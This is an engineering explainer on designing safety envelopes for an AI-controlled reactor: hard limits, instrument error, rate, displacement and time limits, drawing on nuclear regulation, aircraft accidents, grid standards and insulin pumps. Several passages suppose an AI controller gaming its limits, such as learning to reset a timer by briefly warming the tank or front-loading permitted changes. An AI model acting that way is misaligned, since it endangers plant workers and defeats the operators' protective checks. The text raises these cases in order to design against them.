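In the US Code of Federal Regulations, 10 CFR 50.36 separates a nuclear plant's safety limit from the protective setting that takes effect before that limit is reached. The numbers come from the plant's safety analysis, a study of how the reactor would behave in various accidents. The *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training text, gives the example of an analysis that uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch. The plant's technical specifications, which are attached to its operating licence, then impose 1,325 as the limit.

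The *analytical limit* lies between the safety limit and the protective setting, and is the value at which the safety analysis assumes that protective action begins. NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) explains how to leave room for instrument error between the analytical limit and the setting. In the illustrative reactor, the analytical limit would be a true temperature of 108 °C, which leaves 12 °C for the temperature rise from the feed still arriving and the feed already in the tank. Subtracting 2 °C for thermometer error gives the same protective setting as before, 106 °C. Separating the two steps is useful because the people who understand the chemistry are often not the people who calibrate the thermometers.

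The legal consequences depend on which value the plant has passed. After exceeding a safety limit, the operator must notify the Commission, investigate the cause, record the basis for the measures to prevent a repeat, and get the Commission's permission to restart. The operator doesn't need that permission after a shutdown at the protective setting, because the device has worked as intended. But if the operator finds that the automatic system doesn't work as required, the operator must take action, notify the Commission, and conduct a review, even when the plant hasn't exceeded a safety limit.

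An AI-controlled plant could adopt the same distinction. After a trip at 105 °C, the shift crew could restart the example reactor once they had found the cause. After a reading at or above 120 °C, they should need permission from someone outside the shift whose output figures don't depend on a quick restart. The AI should not be able to restart the plant on its own in either case.

Section 50.36 also defines "limiting conditions for operation" as the lowest levels of equipment performance at which the plant may safely run. When the equipment falls below one of these levels, the operator must shut the reactor down or take another action that the specifications permit. The illustrative reactor needs such a condition for its feed valve, because the 105 °C limit is safe only while the valve can close within a minute.

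Shutting down a plant can sometimes make it less safe. For plants that reprocess nuclear fuel, the rule makes an exception where a shutdown would further reduce the margin of safety. Engineers should likewise check whether the protective action at each hard limit could reduce safety. Full cooling is right at the 105 °C limit, but at the 65 °C limit the useful part of the action is closing the feed valve.

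The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposal to revise much of the agency's licensing regulation, would not amend section 50.36.

### Combining instrument errors

The illustrative thermometer is accurate to within 2 °C, but a figure like that usually has several sources of error behind it. Suppose the sensing element can be off by 1.0 °C, the electronics by 0.6 °C, and the calibration can drift by 0.4 °C between checks. The simplest method adds them:

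1.0 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.0 °C

This covers the case in which all three errors are at their largest and point the same way. If they are random and independent, that will rarely happen, so engineers often use the *root-sum-square* instead. They square each error, add the squares and take the square root:

√(1.0² + 0.6² + 0.4²) = √1.52 ≈ 1.2 °C

For this thermometer, combining the errors by root-sum-square instead of plain sum would raise the calculated upper limit by only 0.8 °C. The difference between the two methods grows with the number of errors. For example, nine independent errors of 0.5 °C each total 4.5 °C by plain sum and 1.5 °C by root-sum-square.

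The smaller figure is valid only if the errors are independent. If a hot equipment cabinet affects both the sensor's wiring and the electronics, their errors may rise together, and the root-sum-square would understate the total. A *bias*, an error that is always in the same direction, doesn't cancel out. The method in the NRC guide combines the random, independent errors statistically and then adds the rest. If the thermometer in the example also read 0.5 °C low because it sat near the cold wall of the tank, the allowance for the upper limit would be 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 °C.

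The engineer must also justify the size assigned to each error. The guide endorses a 2018 industry standard published by ISA, the automation society, which lists it as reaffirmed in 2025. For a random error, the standard requires a range that covers it with 95% probability, at a 95% confidence level. The confidence level allows for having few measurements. If the errors follow a bell curve, an engineer with ten calibration results has to multiply their standard deviation by about 3.4 to get such a range, but with a hundred results about 2.2 is enough. When there are too few data for statistics, the engineer must choose a bounding value and document the reason for it.

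Drift is harder to judge. The guide describes an instrument with a quoted drift of 0.25% of its range every six months, in a plant that calibrates it every 24 months. If the drift continues in one direction, it adds up to 1% over the four periods. If the drift in each period is random and independent of the others, the root-sum-square is 0.5%. For a thermometer with a range of 200 °C, these figures are 2 °C and 1 °C. Past calibration records can help show which estimate is more accurate. Until a plant has those records, the plain sum is safer.

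Root-sum-square shouldn't be extended to the other allowances, because the feed arriving during the response and the feed already in the tank are not random errors. The envelope permits both at their maximum, and a single bad series of commands from the AI could produce them together. The limit has to be safe in every state that the rest of the envelope permits, however unlikely. Applying root-sum-square to all three of the upper limit's allowances would reduce the margin from 14 °C to √(2² + 2² + 10²) ≈ 10.4 °C and raise the limit to nearly 110 °C.

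### Too tight or too loose

The margin calculation gives the highest safe upper limit. Engineers may reasonably choose a lower one, because the damage point may be less certain than documented or the tank may contain an impurity that nobody tested. But a lower limit can cause needless shutdowns, which bring the risks of restarting and tempt crews to bypass the protection.

Suppose harmless disturbances push the illustrative reactor above 91 °C about once a month and above 105 °C once in twenty years. A hard limit of 91 °C would then shut the plant down about twelve times a year with no calculated benefit. It would also act before the high alarm, so operators would not get their five minutes to correct a rise.

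A limit of 110 °C would cause even fewer shutdowns than 105 °C, but the true temperature could reach 110 + 2 + 2 + 10 = 124 °C. In most incidents it would stay lower, because the thermometer would be nearly right, the tank would hold little unreacted feed, and the cooling would work. So the plant could run for many years without anyone discovering that the limit was too high.

A limit that is too tight produces a complaint every month, whereas one that is too loose goes unnoticed until an accident. A plant that sets its limits from experience alone will therefore tend to loosen them. The NRC guide offers some support for this. It reports that many older American nuclear plants had set the allowable values for their instruments without a consistent, formal analysis of the errors, and that some settings may have let plants run outside their permitted conditions. Once operators began formal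 evaluations, they found conflicts between the settings in their calibration procedures and the results of the engineering calculations. The guide doesn't give the number of plants or the size of the discrepancies.

In the Bayer accident, people overrode an interlock that guarded against a real hazard, which casts doubt on the idea that people bypass limits mainly because they are too tight. Moving a limit outwards to keep a crew happy is therefore a poor choice, since it reduces protection and may not end the bypassing. CSB (2017) describes a more direct remedy, in which the board recommended that the company's hazard analyses examine the risk of people intentionally bypassing safeguards.

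When a correctly calculated limit still causes too many shutdowns, engineers can reduce the allowances by changing the plant. In the illustrative reactor, the largest gain would come from keeping less unreacted feed in the tank. Halving the permitted amount, from 50 kg to 25 kg, would raise the upper limit by 5 °C. A valve that closed in half the time would raise it by 1 °C, and a perfect thermometer would raise it by 2 °C, although better instruments are often the first thing a plant considers buying.

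## Limiting how fast things may change

The example reactor's monitor closes the feed valve at 105 °C whether the tank took ten minutes or all day to reach that temperature. The rate of heating gives information about the cause that the temperature alone doesn't. A tank that gains a degree an hour may have a fouled cooling jacket, while one that gains two degrees a minute has probably lost its cooling water.

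A limit on how fast a state variable changes lets the monitor detect a fast failure early. A limit on how fast the AI may change its commands contains a bad command before anyone knows it is bad. Engineers use "rate limit" for both, so a specification needs to state which kind it sets.

### How fast the plant is moving

If the cooling fails while the reactor is running at 80 °C with the feed valve fully open, the tank warms by 2 °C per minute and reaches the 105 °C hard limit after 12.5 minutes.

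Normal warming in this reactor never exceeds 1 °C per minute, so an engineer can set a rate limit halfway between the two, at 1.5 °C per minute. The monitor estimates the rate from two readings:

rate = (reading now − reading 2 minutes ago) ÷ 2 minutes

The time between the two readings is the *window*. For the first two minutes after the failure, the older reading is still 80 °C, so the calculated rate climbs gradually. After one minute the thermometer shows 82 °C and the calculated rate is 1 °C per minute. After a minute and a half it shows 83 °C and the rate reaches 1.5 °C per minute. The monitor then acts, 11 minutes earlier than it would have under the hard limit.

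The same worst-case allowances as before total 14 °C, so the true temperature could peak at 97 °C. That leaves a margin of 23 °C below the damage point, compared with 1 °C for a trip at the hard limit.

Subtracting one reading from another also cancels any constant error, so a thermometer that always reads 2 °C low still gives the right rate. But if the thermometer sticks at one value, the calculated rate is zero, and neither the rate limit nor the hard limit works.

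The rate limit can't replace the hard limit. If the reactor lost only half its cooling, the tank would warm by about 1 °C per minute. It sometimes warms that fast in normal running, so the rate limit would never trigger. But the tank would take 15 minutes to reach the high alarm at 95 °C and another 10 to reach the hard limit, which gives an operator a fair chance to fix the problem.

### Choosing the window

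A shorter window would detect the failure sooner, but it would also magnify the random error in each reading. Suppose that error has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. The errors in two independent readings combine by root-sum-square to about 0.14 °C, and the monitor divides this by the window:

error in the rate ≈ 0.14 °C ÷ window

The error is 0.07 °C per minute over two minutes but 1.7 °C per minute over five seconds, which is more than the limit.

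| Window | Typical error in the rate (°C/min) | Time to act after cooling fails | Chance that one calculation exceeds the limit while the tank warms normally at 1 °C/min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1.7 | 4 seconds | about 2 in 5 |
| 30 seconds | 0.28 | 23 seconds | about 1 in 26 |
| 1 minute | 0.14 | 45 seconds | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 2 minutes | 0.07 | 1.5 minutes | less than 1 in a billion |
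| 10 minutes | 0.014 | 7.5 minutes | less than 1 in a billion |

The times ignore noise, and the chances assume errors that follow a bell curve. A monitor that recalculates every second does so 3,600 times an hour, so even a 1 in 5,000 chance of a false shutdown at each calculation adds up. With a one-minute window, the monitor would falsely shut down about half of all hour-long warm-ups at 1 °C per minute. The two-minute window takes 45 seconds longer but practically eliminates these false shutdowns.

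The monitor can also store a reading every five seconds over the same two minutes and fit a straight line through all 25. This roughly halves the error, to about 0.03 °C per minute, but only if the errors in successive readings are independent. Smoothing the signal before it reaches the monitor also reduces noise, but it adds delay, much as a longer window does, because each smoothed value is partly made of old readings.

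### When the speed itself does the damage

In some equipment, a rapid temperature change is harmful even if the temperature stays within its permitted range. When the coolant in a nuclear reactor vessel cools quickly, the inner surface of the thick steel wall contracts while the metal behind it is still hot, which stresses the steel. Repeated heating and cooling uses up the metal's fatigue life.

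Plants therefore limit the rate directly. In NRC records, a specification for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa limits the average rate of coolant temperature change during normal heating and cooling to 100 °F per hour, or just under 1 °C per minute. According to another plant's specification, also in NRC records, the reason for a limit of the same size is that it satisfies the stress limits for repeated cycles.

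The Duane Arnold limit also specifies a window, because it applies to the average over one hour. Taken literally, it would allow the coolant temperature to fall by 100 °F in twenty minutes and then hold steady for forty. An engineer would have to check whether the steel could tolerate this, which depends on how fast heat moves through the wall. The check matters more with an AI in control, because a model rewarded for shorter startups may learn to make the whole permitted change at the start of each window. A second limit over a shorter window would prevent that.

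### How fast the AI may move its command

Suppose the illustrative monitor lets the AI change its feed command by at most 2% of the valve's range per minute. The range is 10 kg/min, so the flow can rise by at most 0.2 kg/min each minute. If the AI raises its command from 5 to 10 kg/min in one step, the monitor clamps the command so that the flow takes 25 minutes to reach the new value. Over the first five minutes, this ramp adds 2.5 kg of extra feed, where the jump would have added 25 kg. Without cooling, the extra feed would cause 0.5 °C of heating instead of 5 °C.

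The specification should state this limit per unit of time. RLCore's *Safety Guardrails*, a product page from a company that sells reinforcement-learning controllers, includes limits on the "change in the action per step". A limit of 2% per step means 2% per minute if the AI acts once a minute. If a software update makes it act every ten seconds, the same setting allows 12% per minute.

The limit must also not slow protective actions. Closing the feed valve from full flow at 2% per minute would take 50 minutes, during which another 250 kg of feed would enter, enough to heat the contents by 50 °C. The limiter should therefore act only on the AI's command, upstream of the point where protective commands enter. Engineers may reasonably let the AI reduce the feed faster than it can increase it, since less feed is usually safer.

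Even with a correct rate limit, a slow drift can go a long way. At 2% per minute the AI can move its command by 60% of the range in half an hour, taking the feed from 3 to 9 kg/min without breaking the limit once. An operator who glances at the screen every few minutes may not notice anything unusual. The envelope needs a separate bound on the total displacement from a value that a person has set:

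|AI's command − operator's value| ≤ 10% of range

If the operator sets 5 kg/min, the AI can vary this between 4 and 6 kg/min. At the maximum rate of change, it takes five minutes to go from the operator's setting to either limit.

Foster (2026), in *The Overlooked Industrial AI Race*, an opinion article in the automation trade press, argues that industrial AI needs "allowable ranges, rate limits and safe states that the model cannot override". A fixed range limits the total movement, but it must be wide enough for every condition in which the plant runs. Over a year, the example reactor may properly use any feed from zero to 10 kg/min, but a move from 3 to 9 would be reckless on a day when the cooling water is unusually warm. A range centred on the operator's value can be much narrower.

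That bound works only if the centre stays where the operator put it. If the software adopted the AI's latest command as the new centre after every restart, six restarts would allow the same 60% drift. An operator can cause the same drift by accepting the AI's current value at the start of each shift without asking why it has moved. The fixed range is therefore still useful as an outer boundary.

### Repeated movements on the 737 MAX

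Boeing's 737 MAX showed how much harm a series of individually limited movements can do. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional software with no learned model. When the *angle of attack* (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, both shortly after take-off.

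During development, Boeing had given MCAS much more authority. AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development*, a trade-press article based on New York Times reporting, puts the original movement at 0.6 degrees in 10 seconds and the final movement at 2.5 degrees in 10 seconds. SCSC, a British professional network for safety engineers, also gives 2.5 degrees at low speeds, falling to around 0.6 degrees as speed increased. An FAA spokesman quoted in AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned* said the increase didn't trigger another safety assessment because it didn't affect high-speed cruise, which the agency considered the most critical phase of flight.

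According to the official review (FAA, 2020), each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of where it already was. If the pilot corrected the movement with the electric trim switch, releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. This cycle could repeat for as long as the sensor reading stayed high, even if the pilot had corrected only part of the previous movement. Two uncorrected movements would total 5 degrees. Eventually the stabiliser was so far out of position that the crews couldn't counter it with the elevator, the smaller surface that the control column moves. SCSC says the original analysis neither considered nor tested repeated activation.

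A false reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor was enough to start the cycle. AVweb reports that the original design used several kinds of sensor, and that Boeing reduced the main input to one sensor in the same change that increased MCAS's authority. On the Lion Air aircraft, the replacement sensor was already miscalibrated when it came from the repair shop. An error from miscalibration persists, so MCAS kept activating.

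Boeing's revised software compares the aircraft's two sensors and allows only one activation for each high-angle event. It also stops moving the stabiliser before the pilots run out of the elevator movement they need to control the aircraft. This last change is the most useful for other plants, because it sets the displacement bound by what the rest of the system can counteract. In the illustrative reactor, an engineer could likewise limit the AI's feed command so that the cooling jacket can still remove the resulting heat on a warm day.

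The FAA also lists maintenance, a missing warning message and the crews' difficulty recognising the failure as causes of the accidents. A displacement bound alone might not have saved either flight. But the FAA concluded that safe flight after a stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure, and a bound on total movement helps meet that requirement without any action from the crew.

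### How a rate limit can cause oscillation

Slowing a command can make a control system less safe, because feedback control depends on timing and a rate limiter delays large corrections.

Suppose the reactor's AI varies its feed command by 10% of the range either side of the average, with a cycle every 10 minutes. A limit of 2% per minute allows only 5% of movement in the 2.5 minutes from average to peak, so the plant receives a zigzag that swings 5% either side of the average instead of 10%. The zigzag also turns late, because when the AI's command starts to fall, the limited command is still below it and keeps rising until the two meet.

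Brieger, Kerr and colleagues, in *Flight Testing of a Rate Saturation Compensation Scheme on the ATTAS Aircraft*, give a standard formula for this lag. For a limiter that is active throughout the cycle, it simplifies to:

lag = arccos(r × P ÷ 4a)

where r is the rate limit, P is the time for one cycle, and a is the size of the swing that the controller asks for. Here the lag is arccos(2 × 10 ÷ 40) = 60°, a sixth of a cycle, or 1 minute 40 seconds. If the AI asks for a swing of 20%, the plant still receives 5%, and the lag grows to 76°, just over two minutes. A swing of 3% never exceeds 2% per minute, so it passes through with no lag at all.

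A rate limit delays corrections, and a late correction can be worse than none. If the AI cuts the feed because the tank is warm, the feed may still be falling after the tank has become cool. The tank then cools further, the AI requests a larger increase, and the limiter delays that larger request for longer. Engineers design feedback loops to tolerate some extra delay, but one large correction may use up that tolerance even when small corrections use none of it. The limiter also reduces the size of the swing, which stabilizes some loops, so the outcome depends on the plant. A displacement bound doesn't have the same drawback, because it cuts off the peaks of a swing without delaying the rest.

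Because the lag appears only with large commands, a system can behave well right up until it fails. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) describes a test of a backup control system on the F-14, a US Navy fighter. The backup system cut the maximum speed of the tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. The team knew the danger and approached a refuelling tanker in stages. The aircraft handled very well to within about five feet of the refuelling basket. On contact it began to oscillate so violently that it finished above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees. On a later flight with a similar event, instruments recorded the pilot's control movements tripling in the seconds before contact, as he switched from holding formation to aiming at the basket.

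### The Gripen accidents

On 8 August 1993, a Swedish Saab JAS 39 Gripen fighter crashed on an island in central Stockholm during a flying display. The pilot ejected unhurt. Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the official Swedish investigation, reconstructed the loss of control from flight recordings.

The Gripen is aerodynamically unstable, so its computer constantly moves the control surfaces to keep it flying, and the same surfaces also carry out the pilot's commands. As the pilot rolled out of a slow turn, he briefly pushed the stick all the way to the right. The surfaces reached their maximum speed and fell behind the commands. The aircraft didn't respond as he expected, so he corrected, and each correction took effect later than the one before. Within about 2.5 seconds the nose was pitching too far for the system to stop it. The cockpit warning came on only after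 the aircraft had become uncontrollable.

Saab had evidence of the problem beforehand. In its simulations, pilots had to work extremely hard to keep control once the wing surfaces were moving at their maximum speed more than about 2% of the time. The investigators found that nobody had analysed the effect thoroughly enough across the whole flight envelope. They also found that test pilots moved the stick much less in the simulator than in real flight, so the large commands that cause the lag were less likely to occur there.

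The same report also attributes the February 1989 crash of the first Gripen prototype to faults in the control system. Flight International counts both aircraft as losses to pilot-induced oscillation, but the National Research Council classes the 1993 crash as non-oscillatory. The Swedish account deserves more weight on this point because it is based on recorded data from the whole sequence, and it describes swings that grew until the aircraft stalled.

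In most of the severe oscillations for which the National Research Council found recordings, the control surfaces were moving at their maximum speed, or rate limit. This doesn't establish that the limit caused the oscillations, because any violent oscillation will drive the surfaces to their limit, whatever started it. The X-15, an American rocket plane, provides stronger evidence. Klyde (2022), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting*, shows that standard calculations without the rate limit predicted good handling for a configuration that oscillated severely on landing. Adding the limit to the calculations accounted for the oscillation.

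All of these cases involve a human pilot and a fast machine, but the lag formula doesn't depend on either. An AI that corrects errors by feedback can have the same problem in a plant where each swing takes ten minutes.

### Reducing the lag

Brieger and colleagues describe three possible remedies. Designers can filter the incoming commands so that they rarely reach the limit, although this makes the aircraft less agile and does nothing about gusts. They can redesign the controller to allow for the limit, which is expensive if they have already tested the old one. Or they can add a correction that operates only while the limiter is active.

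Saab added filters to the Gripen's software. Flight International reports that the new version had 11 filters and removed the delay when a pilot quickly reversed the stick. *Method and Apparatus for Phase Compensation in a Vehicle Control System* (European Patent Office, 2002) describes a circuit for this purpose. It measures the difference between the limited and unlimited signals, filters it, and adds the result back to the input. The limited command can then reverse soon after the controller's command does, without having to catch up first.

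In July 2006, Brieger's team tested a related correction on a modified airliner at the German aerospace centre. They reduced the permitted speed of the aileron commands to 50 or 60% of normal, and two test pilots flew the aircraft without knowing whether the correction was on. In one tracking task, both pilots' oscillation ratings improved from 4 to 2, on a scale where lower is better. But one pilot still experienced two oscillations on final approach with the correction on, and both found the aircraft more sluggish at times. Two pilots are too few to show how reliable the method is.

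Klyde tested a different approach on a Learjet, in which the controls push back against the pilot's hand and the system scales down the commands when the control surfaces fall behind. An AI can't feel this force, but engineers can give it comparable information by sending it the command that the plant actually received. They can also include the limiter in the AI's training simulator. Otherwise the AI may treat a delayed response as a weak one and increase its command.

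In a slow plant, it may be simpler to set the rate limit loosely enough that it doesn't act in normal use. If the reactor's AI may move its feed command by only 10% of the range from the operator's value, engineers could loosen the rate limit from 2% to 10% per minute. The 10-minute swing in the earlier example peaks at 6.3% per minute, so it would pass without lag. A bad command would reach the edge of its permitted range in one minute instead of five, but it still couldn't add more than 1 kg/min of feed, which would heat an uncooled tank by an extra 0.2 °C per minute.

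## Limiting how long a state may last

Suppose the example reactor settles at 67 °C with the feed valve fully open. The temperature is above the lower hard limit of 65 °C and steady, so it breaks neither that limit nor any rate limit. An hour later the tank holds 240 kg of unreacted feed, enough to heat the contents by 48 °C. The low alarm at 70 °C will have sounded, but if nobody responds, nothing closes the valve. The envelope also needs a limit on how long the tank may stay in that condition.

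A state that is harmless for minutes can become dangerous after hours or months. Damage can accumulate, as when a furnace tube runs slightly too hot and weakens over time. A quantity that no instrument measures can build up, such as unreacted feed. A temporary fallback can also become permanent. A plant may switch to a backup controller for an afternoon and still be running on it months later, although nobody assessed it for long-term use.

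### Calculating the limit

The general rule divides the accumulation that the plant can tolerate by the fastest rate at which it can happen, then subtracts the response time:

time limit = (largest tolerable amount − starting amount) ÷ fastest rate − response time

The reactor's upper hard limit allows for at most 50 kg of unreacted feed. Suppose the tank may already contain 10 kg when it cools below 70 °C. Between 65 and 70 °C, 4 of every 10 kg of feed stay unreacted, so at full flow the amount grows by 4 kg/min:

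(50 − 10) ÷ 4 − 1 = 9 minutes

The engineer sets the limit at 8 minutes. By then the tank holds at most 42 kg, and the feed that arrives while the valve closes brings this to 46 kg. As at the lower hard limit, the protective action should only close the feed valve and not cool the tank, because cooling would keep the stored feed from reacting.

The thermometer may read 2 °C high, so the timer has to run whenever the reading is below 72 °C. During startup, if the feed valve opens at 65 °C and the tank warms at 1 °C per minute, the fastest normal rate, the reading reaches 72 °C in seven minutes, with one minute left on the timer. If the tank warms more slowly, the crew should wait until the reading reaches 72 °C before starting the feed, because the timer would otherwise run out.

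A fixed time limit is calculated for full flow. At half flow the feed builds up half as fast, and the same calculation gives 19 minutes. The monitor can account for this with its mass balance, with the timer as a backup in case the flow meter reads low. The monitor should act on whichever reaches its limit first.

### How the 105 °C limit depends on the timer

The margin calculation for the upper hard limit included 10 °C for unreacted feed, which is correct only while the timer keeps that feed below 50 kg. If a crew tired of interruptions had the time limit extended from 8 to 20 minutes, the tank could hold 94 kg of unreacted feed by the time the valve closed. If the tank later warmed to a reading of 105 °C, the true temperature could then rise to about 128 °C, well past the damage point.

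Each extra minute on the timer adds 4 kg of feed and lowers the highest safe upper temperature limit by 0.8 °C. Lengthening the timer could therefore make the 105 °C limit unsafe even though nobody had changed it, so the record for each limit should name the other.

The same dependence makes it harder to raise the temperature limit. Halving the permitted unreacted feed to 25 kg would raise the upper temperature limit by 5 °C but cut the time limit to under three minutes, less than half the time a normal warm-up takes.

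### Timers that reset too easily

The simplest timer starts when the reading drops below 72 °C and resets when the reading rises above it. If the tank stays near 72 °C, thermometer noise alone can reset the timer repeatedly. An AI could also learn to reset it. If the training simulator ends a run with a poor score whenever the timer expires, a policy that briefly warms the tank every few minutes will score well, even though it leaves most of the feed in the tank.

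The relevant time is how long the stored feed takes to clear. Suppose it reacts at no less than 2 kg/min once the reading is above 72 °C. Reducing 46 kg to the starting 10 kg can then take 18 minutes, and very little of the feed clears in a few seconds above 72 °C.

A timer can account for earlier time in the band in three common ways. It can add up the time spent in the band over a *sliding window*, such as the last 30 minutes. It can count down outside the band instead of jumping to zero, at a speed that matches how fast the feed clears. Or it can require a *recovery period*, an unbroken stretch outside the band before the count resets. The table compares these methods for a tank at full flow that repeatedly spends seven minutes in the band and one minute outside it.

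| Illustrative timer | Valve starts to close | Unreacted feed |
|---|---|---|
| Resets on leaving the band | Never | 208 kg after an hour, and rising |
| Allows 8 minutes in any 30 | After 9 minutes | 44 kg |
| Counts down at half speed outside the band | After 9.5 minutes | 46 kg |
| Resets only after 20 unbroken minutes outside | After 9 minutes | 44 kg |

The down-counting timer tracks the amount of built-up feed most closely, but its accuracy depends on the assumed clearing rate. If the feed cleared at 1 kg/min instead of the assumed 2, this timer would allow more feed to build up with each cycle. A recovery period also depends on the clearing rate, but an engineer can make it much longer with little downside, so it is the better choice when the chemistry is uncertain. A sliding window is easy to audit from the plant's records, but it stops counting old time in the band whether or not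 the feed has cleared.

### Damage that never clears

Corrosion permanently removes metal, so a timer for corrosion should never reset just because conditions have improved. Refineries manage this kind of damage with *integrity operating windows*, which the American Petroleum Institute describes in its recommended practice *Integrity Operating Windows* (2021). Citing the institute, Davis's *Implementing an ‘Integrity Operating Window’ Program* defines these windows as limits on process variables that can affect the equipment if the process stays outside those limits for a predetermined length of time.

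The practice divides the limits into three categories. The time scales below come from the trade journal *Inspectioneering*, and the examples come from *Prevent Corrosion and Ensure Reliability*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE).

| Category | Typical time scale | Example from a refinery |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Hours to days | Acidic water at the top of a crude-oil distillation tower |
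| Standard | Weeks to months, or until the next planned shutdown | More sulphur in the feed, which speeds up corrosion above 260 °C |
| Informational | Long term | Nitrogen in the feed, which can lead to salts that pit the metal |

Davis expects an operator to act immediately when a critical limit is exceeded, while an email may be enough for a less urgent limit. A diagram in Inspectioneering's *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment* (2024) makes a similar distinction. In its yellow zone, conditions may shorten the equipment's life and call for close monitoring. In its orange zone, people must return the process to normal immediately.

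These windows rely on people, so most of them are not hard limits. They still matter for an AI controller because an optimiser can exploit the slow ones. If running a furnace slightly hotter improves the yield, the AI may do so every day without any single day looking like an emergency. The useful number is the total time outside the window since inspectors last measured the metal. AIChE recommends logging what operators did after each excursion. The same log could record how long each excursion lasted, and the monitor could tighten the AI's permitted range once the total reached a fixed amount.

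A time limit can't prevent harm that begins before any sensible timer expires, so the envelope needs a hard limit in those cases. API notes that its windows typically don't control damage from unexpected short upsets, such as cracking during startup, and leaves that damage to materials, design and procedures.

### Time limits on the power grid

Standards for the North American grid restrict both how long operators may exceed a limit and how soon equipment may disconnect. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States.

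Exceeding some limits on power flow could lead to cascading blackouts, as MRO's *ERO Enterprise Joint IROL Activity Report Evaluates Revised Methods for Establishing IROLs* explains. Each of these limits has its own maximum time, T<sub>v</sub>, that it can be exceeded before the risk becomes unacceptable. The definition in FERC's *Order Granting Clarification* (2008) caps T<sub>v</sub> at 30 minutes.

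People once disagreed over what the 30 minutes meant. NERC (2008) describes one reading under which operators could exceed the limit in normal operation, provided they corrected it within half an hour. FERC held that operators could exceed it only for a limited time after a sudden failure, while they were working to end the violation, and NERC agreed. An AI controller would need these conditions written into its limits, because an optimiser that gains from running outside a limit will use the full 30 minutes if allowed.

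NERC's *Transmission Operations* prohibits exceeding one of these critical limits for a "continuous duration" longer than T<sub>v</sub>. Taken alone, that wording would permit 29 minutes over the limit, one minute under it and another 29 minutes over. Human operators have little reason to do this, and the same standard requires them to start a corrective plan when they find a limit exceeded. Someone copying the rule into software would have to add a cumulative timer or a recovery period to prevent this.

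A different NERC standard does count cumulatively. Solar farms, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, which can disconnect within milliseconds. If many disconnect during a brief disturbance, the loss of power can make the disturbance worse. NERC's *Frequency and Voltage Ride-through Requirements for Inverter-based Resources* therefore sets the shortest time that they must stay connected. For solar farms and batteries the voltage rules are:

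| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| Above 105%, up to 110% | 30 minutes |
| 90% to 105% | No time limit |
| Below 90% | 6 seconds |
| Below 70% | 3 seconds |
| Below 50% | 1.2 seconds |
| Below 25% | 0.32 seconds |

The permitted time gets shorter as the deviation grows. This pattern suits most time limits because larger deviations usually do harm faster. The shorter limits apply to the total time across all disturbances within any 10 seconds, and equipment may disconnect after more than four voltage deviations in that period. For frequency, which is normally 60 Hz, equipment must tolerate a total of 299 seconds above 61.2 Hz or below 58.8 Hz within 10 minutes. It may disconnect immediately if the frequency goes above 61.8 Hz or below 57 Hz.

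These minimum times can conflict with what the equipment can withstand. The standard lets a plant disconnect when the ratio of voltage to frequency stays more than 10% above normal for over 45 seconds, or more than 18% above for over 2 seconds. Some owners argued that certain installations connected by high-voltage direct current would still risk heat damage. FERC's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025) approved the standard and gave NERC 12 months to decide whether to address that concern. The standard takes effect on 1 October 2026, according to *Understanding NERC PRC-029-1 and PRC-030-1* by HSI, a training company.

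A time limit therefore has to be longer than normal operation needs and shorter than the equipment can tolerate. In the illustrative reactor, a normal warm-up takes seven minutes and the equipment can tolerate nine. If the warm-up took longer than the equipment could tolerate, no limit would work, and the engineers would have to change the plant, perhaps by restricting the feed during startup.

### Insulin pumps and the limits of a safe state

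An automated insulin pump is a controller that many people wear every day. The MiniMed 780G adjusts its insulin delivery according to a glucose sensor under the skin. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood glucose and too little can cause dangerously high glucose, and a dose keeps working for hours after the pump delivers it. The pump has several time limits:

| Condition | Time allowed | What happens next |
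|---|---|---|
| Automatic delivery at its maximum rate | 7 hours | The pump asks for a finger-prick blood test |
| Automatic delivery at its minimum rate | 3 to 6 hours, depending on the reason | The pump asks for a finger-prick blood test |
| Fixed delivery based on past use, without sensor readings | 4 hours | The pump leaves automatic mode |
| Delivery stopped for low glucose, in manual mode | 2 hours | Delivery resumes |

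After seven hours at the maximum, the pump stays in automatic mode and prompts the wearer for a blood test. If it gets none, it delivers insulin at a fixed rate for up to four hours before switching to manual mode, an exit that MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard feature* also describes. This delay gives the wearer time to respond while the pump uses a rate chosen to reduce the risk of low glucose.

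The maximum insulin rate is permissible at any one moment, but seven hours at that rate is suspicious because the glucose should have fallen by then. The sensor may be wrong, or the insulin may not be reaching the body. A long stay at the edge of a permitted range can reveal faults in other systems too. If the reactor's AI keeps its feed command at the edge of the 10% range around the operator's value for half an hour, something has probably changed that the AI cannot correct, and an operator should investigate.

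Stopping insulin protects the wearer when glucose is low, but a long interruption can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The pump therefore resumes background delivery after two hours, even if the sensor still reads below the glucose limit, and sounds an alarm. The automatic stop can then be unavailable for 30 minutes, or for four hours if the wearer never clears the alert. This recovery period keeps repeated stops from adding up to a long one, but it leaves the wearer less protected against low glucose in the meantime.

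Engineers should ask how long each safe state may last. The reactor can stay closed and cold indefinitely, but any unreacted feed stays in the tank, so the restart procedure should assume it is still there.

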